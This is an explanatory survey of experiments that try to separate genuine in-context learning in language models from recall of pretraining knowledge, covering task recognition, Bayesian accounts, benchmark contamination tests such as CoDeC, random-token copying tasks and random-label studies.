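# Experimental tests for telling in-context learning from recall of pretraining knowledge

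## What it means to learn a task from a prompt, and how recall can look the same

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its behaviour depends on its weights, often billions of numbers. During *pretraining*, a developer repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions of the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Most commercial models then go through further rounds of training, and "training" below covers all these stages. After training, the weights stay fixed. A user types a *prompt*, and the model continues it.

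People often put worked examples into the prompt. Take a user who wants to sort film reviews by sentiment and writes:

> A tender, funny film that earns its ending. → positive
>
> Two hours I would like back. → negative
>
> A fine cast wasted on a lifeless script. →

The first two lines are *demonstrations*, input-output examples in the prompt, and the last line is the test item. A competent model continues with "negative". *In-context learning* is a change in what a model does because of material in its prompt, with its weights unchanged. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) brought the term into general use when it presented GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. The paper distinguished few-shot prompts, which for GPT-3 typically held 10 to 100 demonstrations, from one-shot prompts with a single demonstration and zero-shot prompts with only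 an instruction.

The *zero-shot baseline*, the score on the same test items without the demonstrations or reference text, shows how much the prompt material helps, but not what kind of help it gives. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% in the few-shot setting. The demonstrations were other quiz questions with their answers, so they are very unlikely to have taught the model the answers it was tested on. Those facts came from pretraining, and the demonstrations made them easier to recall, perhaps by showing what form an answer should take.

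### The question the GPT-3 paper left open

In their section on GPT-3's limitations, Brown and colleagues called it ambiguous whether few-shot prompting teaches the model a task "from scratch" or whether the model "simply recognizes and identifies tasks that it has learned during training". They described a spectrum. At one end, the training set already contains demonstrations just like those in the test. Further along, the model recognises a familiar task in an unfamiliar format, or adapts to a particular style of a general task such as question answering. At the far end, it learns an entirely new skill. They thought that translation must be learned during pretraining, while unscrambling words and using made-up words seemed most likely to be learned from the prompt. They added that even for humans, it is unclear what people learn from scratch and what they learn from earlier examples.

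A single answer can combine information from the prompt with knowledge from pretraining. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" reports a test in which the prompt defined the made-up verb "to screeg" as swinging a sword at something and asked for an example sentence. GPT-3 wrote "We screeghed at each other for several minutes". The verb's meaning came from the prompt, while the past-tense ending (slightly misspelt) and the construction with "each other" came from training.

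Later researchers tended to favour one reading or the other. MIT's *Solving a machine-learning mystery* explains both in lay terms. In the first, a model trained on text from billions of websites has probably seen something very similar to any task a user shows it, and it repeats the pattern. Ekin Akyürek, a researcher quoted in the piece, hypothesised instead that models do learn new tasks, because they could still learn from a few examples of synthetic data that they could not have seen before.

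### Four routes to the same answer

At least four processes could put the word "negative" after the review of the lifeless script.

The model may have been trained on that review. *Item recall* is answering because the test item, or a near copy, was in the training data. The demonstrations then do little more than show that the user wants a label. *Contamination* is the presence of test items, or closely related items, in the training data.

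In *task recognition* the review can be brand new. The model uses the demonstrations only to identify a task it already learned in training, and then does that task as it would have done anyway. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, give the idea a precise form. If $x_i$ is the $i$-th demonstration's input and $y_i$ its label, a model that only recognises the task satisfies

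$$p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i, y_i\}) = p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}).$$

If a model makes the same predictions whether its prompt pairs each film review with its label or lists the reviews and labels separately, the pairing makes no difference. Film reviews alongside the words "positive" and "negative" are enough to suggest sentiment classification, and such a model would still label new reviews well after a demonstration that labelled a positive review "negative".

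*Component reuse* means solving a new task by combining features or procedures learned in training. A model that had never seen a labelled review might still have a feature that tracks whether a writer is complaining, because that helps predict how a complaint continues. It might also have a procedure for continuing a list by finding the earlier entry most like the current one and repeating its label. Using both, it could label the review about the lifeless script "negative" because it resembles the earlier review about two lost hours.

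In *task learning*, a model gets an input-output rule from the prompt that it did not get from training. A model that had never learned what "negative" means could still infer from the example pairs that this label follows complaints and the other follows praise, and it would also answer correctly. Task learning and component reuse can occur together, with the rule coming from the prompt and the components from training.

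The answer alone cannot separate the four, because the prompt's rule agrees with the model's *semantic prior*, the meaning it expects a label or word to have because of its training. An experimenter has to break that agreement, for example with demonstrations that tag praise as "negative" and complaints as "positive". A model that only recognises the task as sentiment classification will still write "negative" after the lifeless script, while a model that has learned the rule from the pairs will write "positive".

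Pan and colleagues used random and arbitrary labels to separate task recognition from task learning, but they concede that the distinction may not be fundamental. A model might handle an unfamiliar mapping by tracing it back to concepts from pretraining, and task learning would then be "an advanced form of 'task recognition'". *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) gives decent evidence that the two are separable inside the network. It identifies separate sets of attention heads for them (attention heads are the units that move information between tokens in a transformer, the standard design for language models). Removing the recognition heads made task recognition collapse, while removing the learning heads mainly lowered accuracy. These results do not rule out the possibility that Pan and colleagues raise, since a head that pushes towards the right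 label could be applying a new rule or selecting an old one.

### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives a mathematical theory for the view that prompts only pick out rules learned in pretraining. It treats the prompt as evidence about which of many learned concepts applies, where a concept is a hidden property of a whole document that governs how its text runs. In the paper's example, Wikipedia biographies tend to go from name to nationality to occupation. A model that infers the concept early predicts the rest of the page better, so pretraining favours this inference. Given the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the model makes the same inference and completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

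Xie and colleagues write the prediction as an integral over concepts. For a list of separate concepts it becomes a sum:

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{concept}} p(\text{answer} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt}).$$

The probability of an answer is a weighted average of its probabilities under each concept, where the weights are how probable the prompt makes each concept. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has two concepts that might fit the film prompt, sentiment labelling and topic labelling, and that "negative" has a probability of 0.95 under the first and 0.05 under the second. When both concepts are equally likely, the probability of "negative" is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5. If the demonstrations raise the probability of the sentiment concept to 0.9, it becomes 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. The model has not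 become better at judging sentiment, because the probability of "negative" under the sentiment concept was 0.95 throughout.

The harder part of the argument concerns how odd prompts are as text. No ordinary biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so these joins add noise to the inference. Xie and colleagues model each document as the output of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unseen states and emits a token from each. They then compare a rival concept $\theta$ with the prompt's true concept $\theta^*$:

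$$r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \log \frac{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)}{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta^*)}.$$

After $n$ demonstrations, the evidence has multiplied the rival's weight, relative to the true concept's, by $\exp(n \cdot r_n(\theta))$. If $r_n$ converges to a negative value, this factor shrinks exponentially and the rival's weight becomes negligible compared with the true concept's. They prove that this happens when the evidence within each demonstration, summed over its tokens, exceeds the error from the unnatural joins between demonstrations. Longer demonstrations therefore help, and the inputs provide evidence as well as the labels.

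Xie and colleagues also trained small models on GINC, an artificial dataset of about 10 million tokens generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations, which went up to 64, but in-context learning failed on prompts from five random concepts outside the training family. A score that rises with more demonstrations may therefore show that a model is identifying a concept from its training data, not learning a new task.

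The proof assumes that the prompt's concept belongs to the pretraining family, so it explains only task recognition. A failure after training on five concepts is also weak evidence about models with more varied training. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on linear functions. They found that as the training tasks became more diverse, the models switched from a solution that worked only within the range of those tasks to one that worked across the whole task space.

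A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab extends the theory to some unseen tasks. It discusses a prompt that maps sports to animals and vegetables to sports, an unnatural task that a model nevertheless performed almost perfectly. The post proposes treating a concept as a combination of several hidden variables, so that a model can assemble an unseen task from general operations such as swapping and copying. This is a Bayesian form of component reuse. But if concepts combine freely enough, the family of concepts already contains almost any rule a person could put in a prompt, and selecting a known concept is no longer distinct from learning a new one.

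### Standards for genuine learning

At least three standards are in use for deciding whether a result counts as learning. The strictest requires that nothing specific to the task come from training, neither the rule nor its parts. This is the far end of the spectrum that Brown and colleagues describe. Hardly any task in a human language can meet this standard, because the model already learned the meanings of familiar words in training.

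A more lenient standard requires only that the rule, or the knowledge, come from the prompt. *CL-bench* (2026), a benchmark for what it calls context learning, uses this standard. The knowledge has to be new, but the model can use reasoning abilities it already has to apply it. The benchmark reserves "in-context learning" for tasks shown through examples, but the term as defined above also covers context learning. GPT-3's sentence about screeging would meet this standard but not the strict one.

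Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, asks instead how efficiently a system acquires a skill. His complaint about ordinary benchmarks is that a developer with unlimited training data, or unlimited freedom to build in prior knowledge, can "buy" any level of skill at a task known in advance. He therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, and schematically each task contributes

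$$\text{expected value of } \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}.$$

The generalisation term is large when the behaviour needed at test time differs greatly from the simplest behaviour that would have done well during practice. A language model scores very low on this measure for labelling film reviews, because its priors cover nearly the whole task. Chollet built the first ARC-AGI puzzles on these principles. He does not claim that his definition of intelligence is the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue on his paper, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but accepts that such efficiency is a manifestation of it.

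Under all of these standards, a model may use its pretraining, since a network with random weights would continue a prompt with noise. The ability to pick up a pattern from a prompt is a product of pretraining. Brown and colleagues call pretraining the outer loop of learning and in-context learning the inner loop. *Nested Learning* (2025) similarly interprets their definition of in-context learning as the use of pretraining knowledge to infer and perform a new task from its context. Chollet argues more generally that learning from data requires assumptions about the data. He wants tests to control for a system's prior knowledge of the world, but not for its priors about how to learn, because those "*are* intelligence". He admits that the boundary between the two is partly subjective. It is even harder to draw in a language model, because the same pretraining supplies both.

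### How much the prompt must supply

An easier question to answer is how much of the task the prompt must provide. The *information the prompt must supply* is what a solver who already knew everything in the training data would still have to learn from the prompt to do the task. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with both answers equally likely. This measure, which does not come from any of the works cited here, puts very different experiments on one scale.

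With its ordinary labels, the film prompt must supply close to zero bits, because the solver already knows what reviews are and what "negative" means, and at most needs to see what the user wants. If the user may or may not have swapped the two labels, the prompt must supply 1 bit, and a single correct demonstration is enough. If the classes are known but their labels are new symbols, there are $k!$ ways to assign $k$ symbols to $k$ classes, so the prompt must supply $\log_2(k!)$ bits, which is 1 bit for two classes, 4.6 for four and 21.8 for ten. If each of 100 unrelated items has an arbitrary yes or no label, the prompt must supply 100 bits.

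The same count applies to the Bayesian account, where picking one of GINC's five equally likely concepts takes $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits. Chollet's formalism contains a similar measure, the length of the shortest program that produces a task's solution given the system's state before the task. No general procedure can compute that length, unlike the number of label assignments. Song, Li and colleagues (2025) take a related theoretical approach in *A Framework for Quantifying How Pre-Training and Context Benefit In-Context Learning*, deriving a relation between in-context performance, context length and the divergence between the pretraining distribution and that of the task in the prompt.

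The bit counts assume that the solver starts with no preference among the possibilities, but real models have strong semantic priors. A model that gives swapped labels a one-in-a-thousand chance needs about 10 bits of evidence to reach even odds, although the bit count for that choice is only 1. A high count also doesn't prove that a task is hard. A prompt that lists 100 arbitrary labels supplies 100 bits, but if the test item is one of the hundred, a model can answer by finding that item in the prompt and copying its label.

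## Memorised benchmark items and patterns built from random tokens

Many standard benchmarks were on the web before developers collected the training data for the models now tested on them. A model may therefore have seen the test items in training, and demonstrations from the same benchmark could help mainly by prompting the model to recall them. One way to check is to measure whether demonstrations make a model reproduce more of a benchmark's text.

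### Memorised text in few-shot prompts

Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, ran this check on GPT-4 with four public datasets that earlier contamination tests had traced to the model's training data. The model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another in WNLI and RTE, sort questions by the kind of answer they need in TREC, and sort Wikipedia entries into 14 classes in DBpedia.

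They drew 200 items from each dataset and cut each one 60 to 80% of the way through. GPT-4 received the first part and had to write the rest. Given "How many cubic feet of space does a", it wrote "gallon of water occupy?", exactly as in TREC. An item counted as memorised if the completion matched the original exactly or nearly. GPT-4 graded the completions first, and human checkers then changed 5% of its grades.

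The prompt also included 0, 25, 50, 100 or 200 other items from the same dataset as demonstrations, cut the same way and shown with their labels. With no demonstrations, GPT-4 reproduced between 11% and 16.5% of the items, depending on the dataset. It reproduced 18% to 63.5% with 25 or 50 demonstrations, and 24% to 75% with 100 or 200. TREC levelled off at around 40% and DBpedia at around 53%, while WNLI rose to 75% and RTE reached only 24%. Removing the labels from the demonstrations made little difference except in WNLI, where several items share a first sentence and the label helps identify the right ending.

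Golchin and colleagues then measured GPT-4's accuracy on the same items with ordinary few-shot prompts. Demonstrations raised accuracy on WNLI, TREC and DBpedia, where few-shot prompts elicited about 40% or more of the items from memory, and lowered it on RTE. The correlation between memorisation and accuracy across the five prompt sizes was 1.00 for WNLI, 0.91 for TREC, 0.88 for DBpedia and −0.30 for RTE. GPT-4 was also more accurate on memorised items than on the others at nearly every prompt size.

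In an appendix, Golchin and colleagues square these correlations and read the result as the share of the improvement that memorisation explains, which for WNLI is all of it. The correlations don't justify this reading, because each rests on five points and the number of demonstrations affects both memorisation and accuracy. In an invented example, memorisation goes 15, 50, 60, 70, 75% as demonstrations are added, and accuracy goes 60, 70, 72, 73, 74%. The correlation is 0.99, but the demonstrations might have raised accuracy by showing which labels to use, and memorisation by showing that the user wanted a completion. Any two quantities that jump at the first batch of demonstrations and then flatten will correlate about this well.

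The 40% level is no better supported, because three datasets fall on one side of it and only RTE falls on the other. Any other feature that distinguishes RTE would separate them equally well. The higher accuracy on memorised items is also hard to interpret, because it appeared even without demonstrations, and items that are easy to reproduce may simply be easy to label.

I would also expect some of the matches to be guesses.

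One WNLI item begins "Pete envies Martin although he is very successful", and its second sentence is "Pete is very successful". A model that has just read 25 such pairs could work out that the second sentence replaces the pronoun with a name, and would then have a fair chance of writing the right name without having seen the item. Golchin and colleagues ran the completion test only on data they believed GPT-4 had seen. Running it on similar items written after GPT-4's training would show how many matches come from guessing.

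*Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) uses a better-controlled design, scoring each passage alone, after a related document and after an irrelevant one. The score is the log-probability of the passage's ending given its beginning, and only the preceding document changes. This separates the effect of related text from the effect of any extra text in the prompt.

An experimenter has to control the training data to show that memorised items cause higher scores. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes work that pretrained models from scratch on corpora containing either benchmark inputs alone or inputs with their answers, at varying frequencies. It concludes from such interventions that models memorise and use benchmark data. This shows that recall can raise a score, but not how much of the benefit of demonstrations comes from recall.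 Measuring that would require testing each model in the same experiment with and without demonstrations.

### Datasets released before and after training

Release dates offer an easier comparison, because a model can't have trained on a dataset that did not yet exist. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2023) tested 12 models, from the GPT-3 series to open models such as LLaMA, on 16 classification datasets. Of the 192 model-dataset pairs, 136 had a dataset released before the developer collected the model's training data, and 56 had one released afterwards.

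For each pair, they tested whether the model beat the majority baseline, the score from giving every item the most common label. Models beat it significantly more often on the older datasets, with and without demonstrations. On datasets with no sign of contamination, models rarely beat it by a statistically significant margin, even with few-shot prompts. The newest models in the comparison date from March 2023, so this result provides little evidence of what later models can do with a new task.

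Li and Flanigan tested whether newer datasets were simply harder. They removed tasks known to be difficult for language models and checked the rest with a model fine-tuned on each task. Its accuracy had no relation to the release year ($R^2 = 0.001$). They also considered whether later GPT-3 models had just become better at following instructions. Between two successive versions, scores rose on datasets from before 2021 and fell on later ones, which general improvement would not explain.

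Release dates are also an imperfect guide to whether a model has seen a dataset. GPT-3 models did suspiciously well on FOMC, a dataset released after their training data was collected. Its creators had tested GPT-3 on it before releasing it, and Li and Flanigan suggest that OpenAI may have used those queries to update its models.

Li and Flanigan's direct evidence is less consistent. They searched the small fine-tuning datasets of Alpaca and Vicuna, two models built on LLaMA, for examples of each task. Alpaca's data held eight examples of SST-2, a film-review sentiment task, and Alpaca improved on LLaMA by 14.6% there. Vicuna's data held none, and Vicuna did 1% worse than LLaMA. But Alpaca also improved by 24.2% on CREPE, another of the datasets, although its data held no examples of that task. On Spider, where models translate questions into database queries, they found a correlation of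 0.88 between a model's accuracy and the number of queries it reproduced word for word. They take this as strong evidence of contamination, but a good model will often write the standard query without having seen it, so some correlation would be expected anyway.

Task contamination here means that the pretraining data included training examples of the task, whether or not it included the test items. A model can then recognise the task even when it can't recall the test items. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) illustrates the difference with GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. A model that has seen three such problems may have to reason through the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 can treat the next as a familiar pattern.

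### Using demonstrations to detect contamination

Demonstrations can themselves serve as a contamination test. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, found that examples from a dataset usually raise a model's confidence on other items if the dataset is new to it, and may lower it if the model trained on that dataset. Their method, CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context), has four steps:

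1. Take an item $x$ and compute the average log-probability that the model gives to its tokens.
2. Put one or more other items from the same dataset in front of $x$ and compute the average again, over the tokens of $x$ only.
3. Subtract the first average from the second to get the change in confidence, $\Delta(x)$.
4. Repeat for all $N$ items and report the share for which confidence fell:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\Delta(x_i) < 0].$$

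The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when confidence fell and 0 otherwise, so if confidence fell on 870 of 1,000 items, the score is 87%. Zawalski and colleagues used a single context item, averaged over five random choices of that item, and ignored the first ten tokens of $x$, where the switch between texts could distort the result.

They give an example of each outcome with Pythia 1.4B, an open model trained on a public corpus, the Pile. The Pile does not include GSM8K, and when a GSM8K problem about ticket prices preceded one about boys and girls in a class, most tokens of the second problem became more probable. Physics abstracts from ArXiv are in the Pile, and when an abstract about a trapped ion preceded one about trapping ultracold atoms, nearly every token of the second became less probable, although the two abstracts are closer in subject than the two maths problems.

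Zawalski and colleagues attribute the fall to the model having already absorbed the dataset's style and vocabulary, so that more examples add little and disturb the memorised sequences. On models with known training data, the method scored a randomly chosen training dataset higher than a randomly chosen unseen one 99.9% of the time, compared with 89.6% for the best of three older methods. Fine-tuning a model on a dataset raised that dataset's score above 90%.

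A Qwen 2.5 model scored 100% on GSM8K's training set and 27% on its test set. This is consistent with Qwen's technical report, which says the developers deliberately trained on the GSM8K training set and removed questions that overlapped heavily with the test set. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 84% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, while Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron-Ultra, with 253 billion weights, scored no more than 22% on any benchmark tested.

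On the project page for the paper, Zawalski and colleagues give scores for newer models, including these:

| Model | Humanity's Last Exam | LiveCodeBench v5 | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 88% | 87% | 76% | 21% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 87% | 81% | 50% | 27% |
| GLM-4.7 | 79% | 56% | 46% | 64% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 58% | 42% | 38% | 86% |

The page treats scores above 80% as strong evidence of contamination, scores below 40% as no evidence, and the rest as ambiguous. The paper put the lower boundary at 60%, because very varied datasets can reach that level without contamination. A high score doesn't prove that the test items were in the training data, since training on similar questions has the same effect. It can also be a false alarm. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B scored over 99% on every dataset, apparently because its later training made it tend to end the text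 and start a chat. Llama-4-Scout scored 21% on AIME 2024, which suggests that its high scores on other datasets are not an artefact of this kind.

Golchin and colleagues found that demonstrations help GPT-4 reproduce memorised text, whereas CoDeC relies on demonstrations making memorised text less probable. Both can be true because the two methods measure different things. Golchin and colleagues had GPT-4 write its most probable continuation, so their result depends only on whether the right token is the most probable one at each step. Suppose the last three tokens of a passage have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 without demonstrations, and a wrong token has 0.5 at the third position. With demonstrations, the right tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4, and no wrong token is above 0.3. The probability of the whole ending has fallen from 0.24 to 0.20, which CoDeC would take as a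 sign of contamination, yet the model now writes the ending correctly.

The number of demonstrations also differs. CoDeC normally uses one, while Golchin and colleagues went straight from none to 25. Zawalski and colleagues report that confidence on training data falls with the first example and then slowly rises again. The findings are therefore compatible, but only applying both measures to the same model and items could show whether this is the full explanation.

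### Patterns that training could not have supplied

All of this evidence concerns public datasets in ordinary language. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, responded with tasks that a model is very unlikely to have memorised. Their broad definition of memorisation includes solving a task because the training text had similar short-range word statistics. Four of their six tasks use randomly chosen tokens, so a model has no such statistics to exploit.

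The simplest pattern built from random tokens is sequence copying, in which a model has to find an earlier occurrence of a token sequence and copy what came after it. For example, in the prompt "Category 40 ids node struction Yolk yes Category 40 ids node", the correct next token is "struction", because it followed "Category 40 ids node" the first time. "Yolk yes" is random filler. A harder version inserts different random tokens into the pattern each time, so that the two occurrences no longer match exactly.

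In the word-index task, the demonstrations show which position to copy from. For example, after "40 ids node → ids" and "Tim crane yes → crane", the answer for "total mark Yolk" is "mark", the middle word. In the word-content task, the label depends on whether a particular token appears in a random sequence, which makes the task a minimal form of classification with arbitrary labels.

Niu and colleagues ran 1,000 examples of each task on the Pythia models, a family of ten that range from 14 million to 12 billion weights, and on several of Meta's LLaMA models. An answer counted as correct if the model gave the right token the highest probability. The table shows part of the results, in per cent:

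| Task | Pythia 70M | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 12B | LLaMA 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, pattern of 10 tokens | 4.8 | 51.8 | 99.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Same, with 10 random tokens inserted | 0.2 | 8.7 | 45.2 | 76.1 | 70.7 | 93.7 |
| Word index, last of four | 0.0 | 16.2 | 62.6 | 89.3 | 90.1 | 99.1 |
| Word index, second of four | 0.0 | 2.8 | 12.8 | 18.4 | 22.4 | 40.0 |
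| Word content, no distractors | 25.5 | 55.2 | 97.5 | 96.4 | 99.4 | 100.0 |
| Word content, 10 distractors | 18.6 | 37.1 | 65.7 | 60.5 | 66.9 | 71.8 |

Recall of memorised items cannot explain the copying scores. Ten tokens drawn uniformly at random from a list of only 5,000 words can form $5{,}000^{10}$, or about $10^{37}$, patterns. A corpus of a trillion tokens contains at most $10^{12}$ runs of ten, so the chance that it contains a given pattern is about 1 in $10^{25}$. For recall to supply the answer, the same random target would also have to follow the pattern in the training text.

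Copying is still a weak test of task learning. The prompt supplies the answer, but a model can learn the rule "continue as you did last time" in pretraining, because it is useful throughout ordinary text. The design therefore rules out recall of memorised items, but not reuse of components learned in pretraining.

The word-index task requires more information from the prompt, because the demonstrations must show which of four words to copy, which takes 2 bits. Pythia 12B scored 77.8% when the answer was the first word, 22.4% for the second, 29.7% for the third and 90.1% for the last. On the middle positions it did about as well as random choice among the four words. But the four scores add up to 220%, and a model that ignored which position the demonstrations used could total at most 100%. The demonstrations must therefore have changed the rule it applied, at least between the first word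 and the last. It could have selected that rule from copying procedures it already had, so the result doesn't rule out task recognition.

Niu and colleagues state in their introduction that the random-token results refute Golchin and colleagues, but later say that the results do not contradict Golchin and colleagues' findings. The later statement is right, because GPT-4 can draw on memorised text when the test is a public benchmark, and Pythia can also follow a pattern that was never in its training data.

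### Rare tokens and the limits of a symbolic rule

A symbolic algorithm applies the same operation whatever symbols it receives. Olsson and colleagues (2022) described in-context copying this way and traced it to induction heads. These are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token (A) and copy the token that followed it (B), and the paper claimed that they work "regardless of what A and B are". If that were strictly true, models would copy rare tokens as easily as common ones.

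To test this, Niu and colleagues needed to know how often each token occurs in the training data. Counting tokens takes a lot of computation, and it is impossible when a developer keeps the corpus secret, so they used a token's position in the model's vocabulary as a substitute. The usual method of building a vocabulary merges the most common character sequences first, so common tokens tend to come early. They repeated the copying task with tokens from successive blocks of 1,000 vocabulary entries.

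Accuracy fell as the tokens' vocabulary numbers rose. The correlation was about −0.70 for the 1.4-billion and 6.9-billion models and −0.76 for the 12-billion model. Accuracy on ordinary whole words was between 98.6% and 99.9%, higher than on any block of tokens, even the lowest-numbered one. This suggests that frequency isn't the only factor. Many vocabulary entries are word fragments, which may make them harder to copy. Vocabulary position is also only a rough guide to frequency, because developers often build the vocabulary from a corpus that differs from the model's training data.

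The drop is evidence against a purely symbolic rule, which would work equally well on any tokens. It is weaker evidence against a copying mechanism. Training updates a network's representation of a rare token less often, so an otherwise sound copying mechanism could still fail because the representation it has to match is poor.

Niu and colleagues also tracked how the ability developed, using published copies of each Pythia model saved throughout training. Up to step 512 of 143,000, where a step is one update of the weights, Pythia 12B could barely copy, with accuracies of at most 0.8% even on the most common tokens. By step 1,000 it had begun to copy, much better with common tokens than with rare ones. The gap narrowed between steps 2,000 and 4,000 but never closed. Across the larger Pythia models, the strength of the correlation with vocabulary position fell from about 0.95 around step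 1,000 to about 0.7 by step 20,000, and stayed there.

They conclude from this that neither more training nor larger models will remove the gap. The Pythia results support that conclusion within one model family, up to 12 billion weights. It looks less secure for the other weaknesses they report. With ten random tokens inserted into the pattern, LLaMA 3.1 8B scored 93.7% and the larger Pythia 12B scored 70.7%, so something about how developers train a model can make a large difference.

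They also took the matrix that Pythia 12B uses to convert its final internal state to token scores, split it into 5,120 directions, and measured how much each direction alone raised the score of the correct answer. In all six tasks, the strongest single direction peaked at around step 1,000, and the number of strong directions peaked at around step 20,000 before declining. The frequency gap was widest at the first of these points and settled at the second. Niu and colleagues hypothesise that the two developments are connected, but a match in timing within one model is weak evidence for that.

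### Tasks that need stored knowledge as well

The other two tasks combine a pattern in the prompt with facts from training. In token translation, the prompt gives pairs such as "cat → Katze" and "owl → Eule", and the model has to translate "dog". The pairs show that the task is translation into German, but the word "Hund" has to come from pretraining. Translation developed much later in training than copying and improved steadily with model size, without the sudden jump between steps 512 and 1,000.

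In the counterfactual task, a model must suppose that two countries have swapped capitals. If Canada and Germany swap, Canada's capital becomes Berlin, and the model must complete the statement about Germany's. The correct answer, Ottawa, is not in the prompt, and the semantic prior favours Berlin, so the model has to recall Canada's real capital and assign it to Germany. Performance fluctuated heavily during training, more than on any other task. A model could also reach the correct answer by elimination, since the prompt already uses Berlin and Ottawa is the only other capital of a country it mentions.

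### What a search of the training corpus can establish

Researchers can search an open corpus such as the Pile for a test item. Finding it shows that the model could have memorised it, but failing to find it is weaker evidence that the model never saw it. Li and Flanigan point out that the corpus may contain the same example in another file format, or with its text cleaned up or tokenised differently, and a search for the exact string will miss it. Such a search will also miss paraphrases and translations. Niu and colleagues accept that even full access to the corpus cannot completely rule out contamination for natural language tasks, and they do not claim that their translation and capital-swapping items were absent from the corpus.

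Generating fresh items helps only if there are enough possible items. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) cautions that building questions from a template doesn't guarantee that they are absent from a large corpus. There are only 8,100 ways to add one two-digit number to another, and a web-scale corpus could easily contain them all. There are so many possible random ten-token patterns that any given one is very unlikely to be in the corpus, so the experimenter doesn't need to see the corpus.

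Neither a search nor a calculation of this kind can show that a model had no training in the operation being tested. Web pages repeat menus, headers and legal notices, and training rewards a model for predicting the second copy by finding the first and continuing it. A model can therefore get a lot of training in copying even if "Category 40 ids node struction" never appears in its training data.

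## Prompts with random or flipped labels

Some experiments keep a familiar task, such as sorting film reviews, and change only the labels in the demonstrations, whereas the random-token tests remove everything familiar from the task. Random labels carry no information about how to sort the reviews, so a model that still sorts them well must be using what it learned in training. Flipped labels are consistently wrong, so they conflict with the model's semantic prior.

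### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, compared three prompts: the test item alone, the item after 16 correctly labelled demonstrations, and the item after 16 demonstrations with labels drawn at random from the task's label set. They tested six language models, ranging from one with 774 million weights to GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, but ran the two largest models on only six of these. They scored each model with both a direct method, which picks the label with the highest probability given the input, and a channel method, which picks the label that makes the input most probable.

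Replacing correct labels with random ones lowered nearly all the models' scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Even with all 16 labels wrong, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of the benefit of demonstrations on multiple-choice questions, though it lost nearly 10 points in classification. Other changes to the demonstrations had larger effects. Under direct scoring, using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points more than using random labels from the task's own label set. For most of the models tested, replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated corpus reduced scores by 3 to 16 points.

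This pattern fits task recognition, with the demonstrations mainly showing what the inputs and labels look like. Min and colleagues say their findings suggest that models "do not learn new tasks at test time" if learning means capturing the input-label correspondence. They think models do learn under a broader definition that includes adapting to the label set and the format.

Experiments with random labels show that a model can do a familiar task without information from the example pairs. They don't support the strict conclusion that it can't learn from the pairs, because they don't test what it would do with pairs that contained new information. Similarly, a fluent French speaker may translate a menu equally well with a good dictionary or a scrambled one, and still be able to use a dictionary.

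The finding itself also turned out to depend on the setup. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, varied the share of correct labels, $s$, on 17 classification datasets and fitted a straight line to the scores:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s.$$

With direct scoring and accuracy as the measure, the slope $\beta_1$ reached 0.309, so accuracy fell by about 0.3 points for each percentage point of wrong labels. Random labels in a two-class task are right half the time, so at this slope they would lower accuracy by about 15 points, far more than the 2.6 points that Min and colleagues reported.

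The slope varied widely between datasets, from slightly below zero to 0.815 on a hate speech dataset. It was lowest where the model could barely do the task even with correct labels. A model near chance has little accuracy to lose, so including these datasets in an average makes labels look unimportant. Min and colleagues themselves report a loss of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on a financial sentiment dataset.

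On the hate speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between correct and entirely wrong labels, but label frequencies can cause part of such a gap. If 90% of posts are harmless, a model that always writes the most common label in its prompt will score 90% with correct demonstrations and 10% with flipped ones, without using the posts' content. Yoo and colleagues therefore repeated the test on imbalanced datasets with equal numbers of each label in the prompt. The average slope was still 0.189 for GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights, and 0.308 for GPT-J, so label frequencies don't explain the whole effect.

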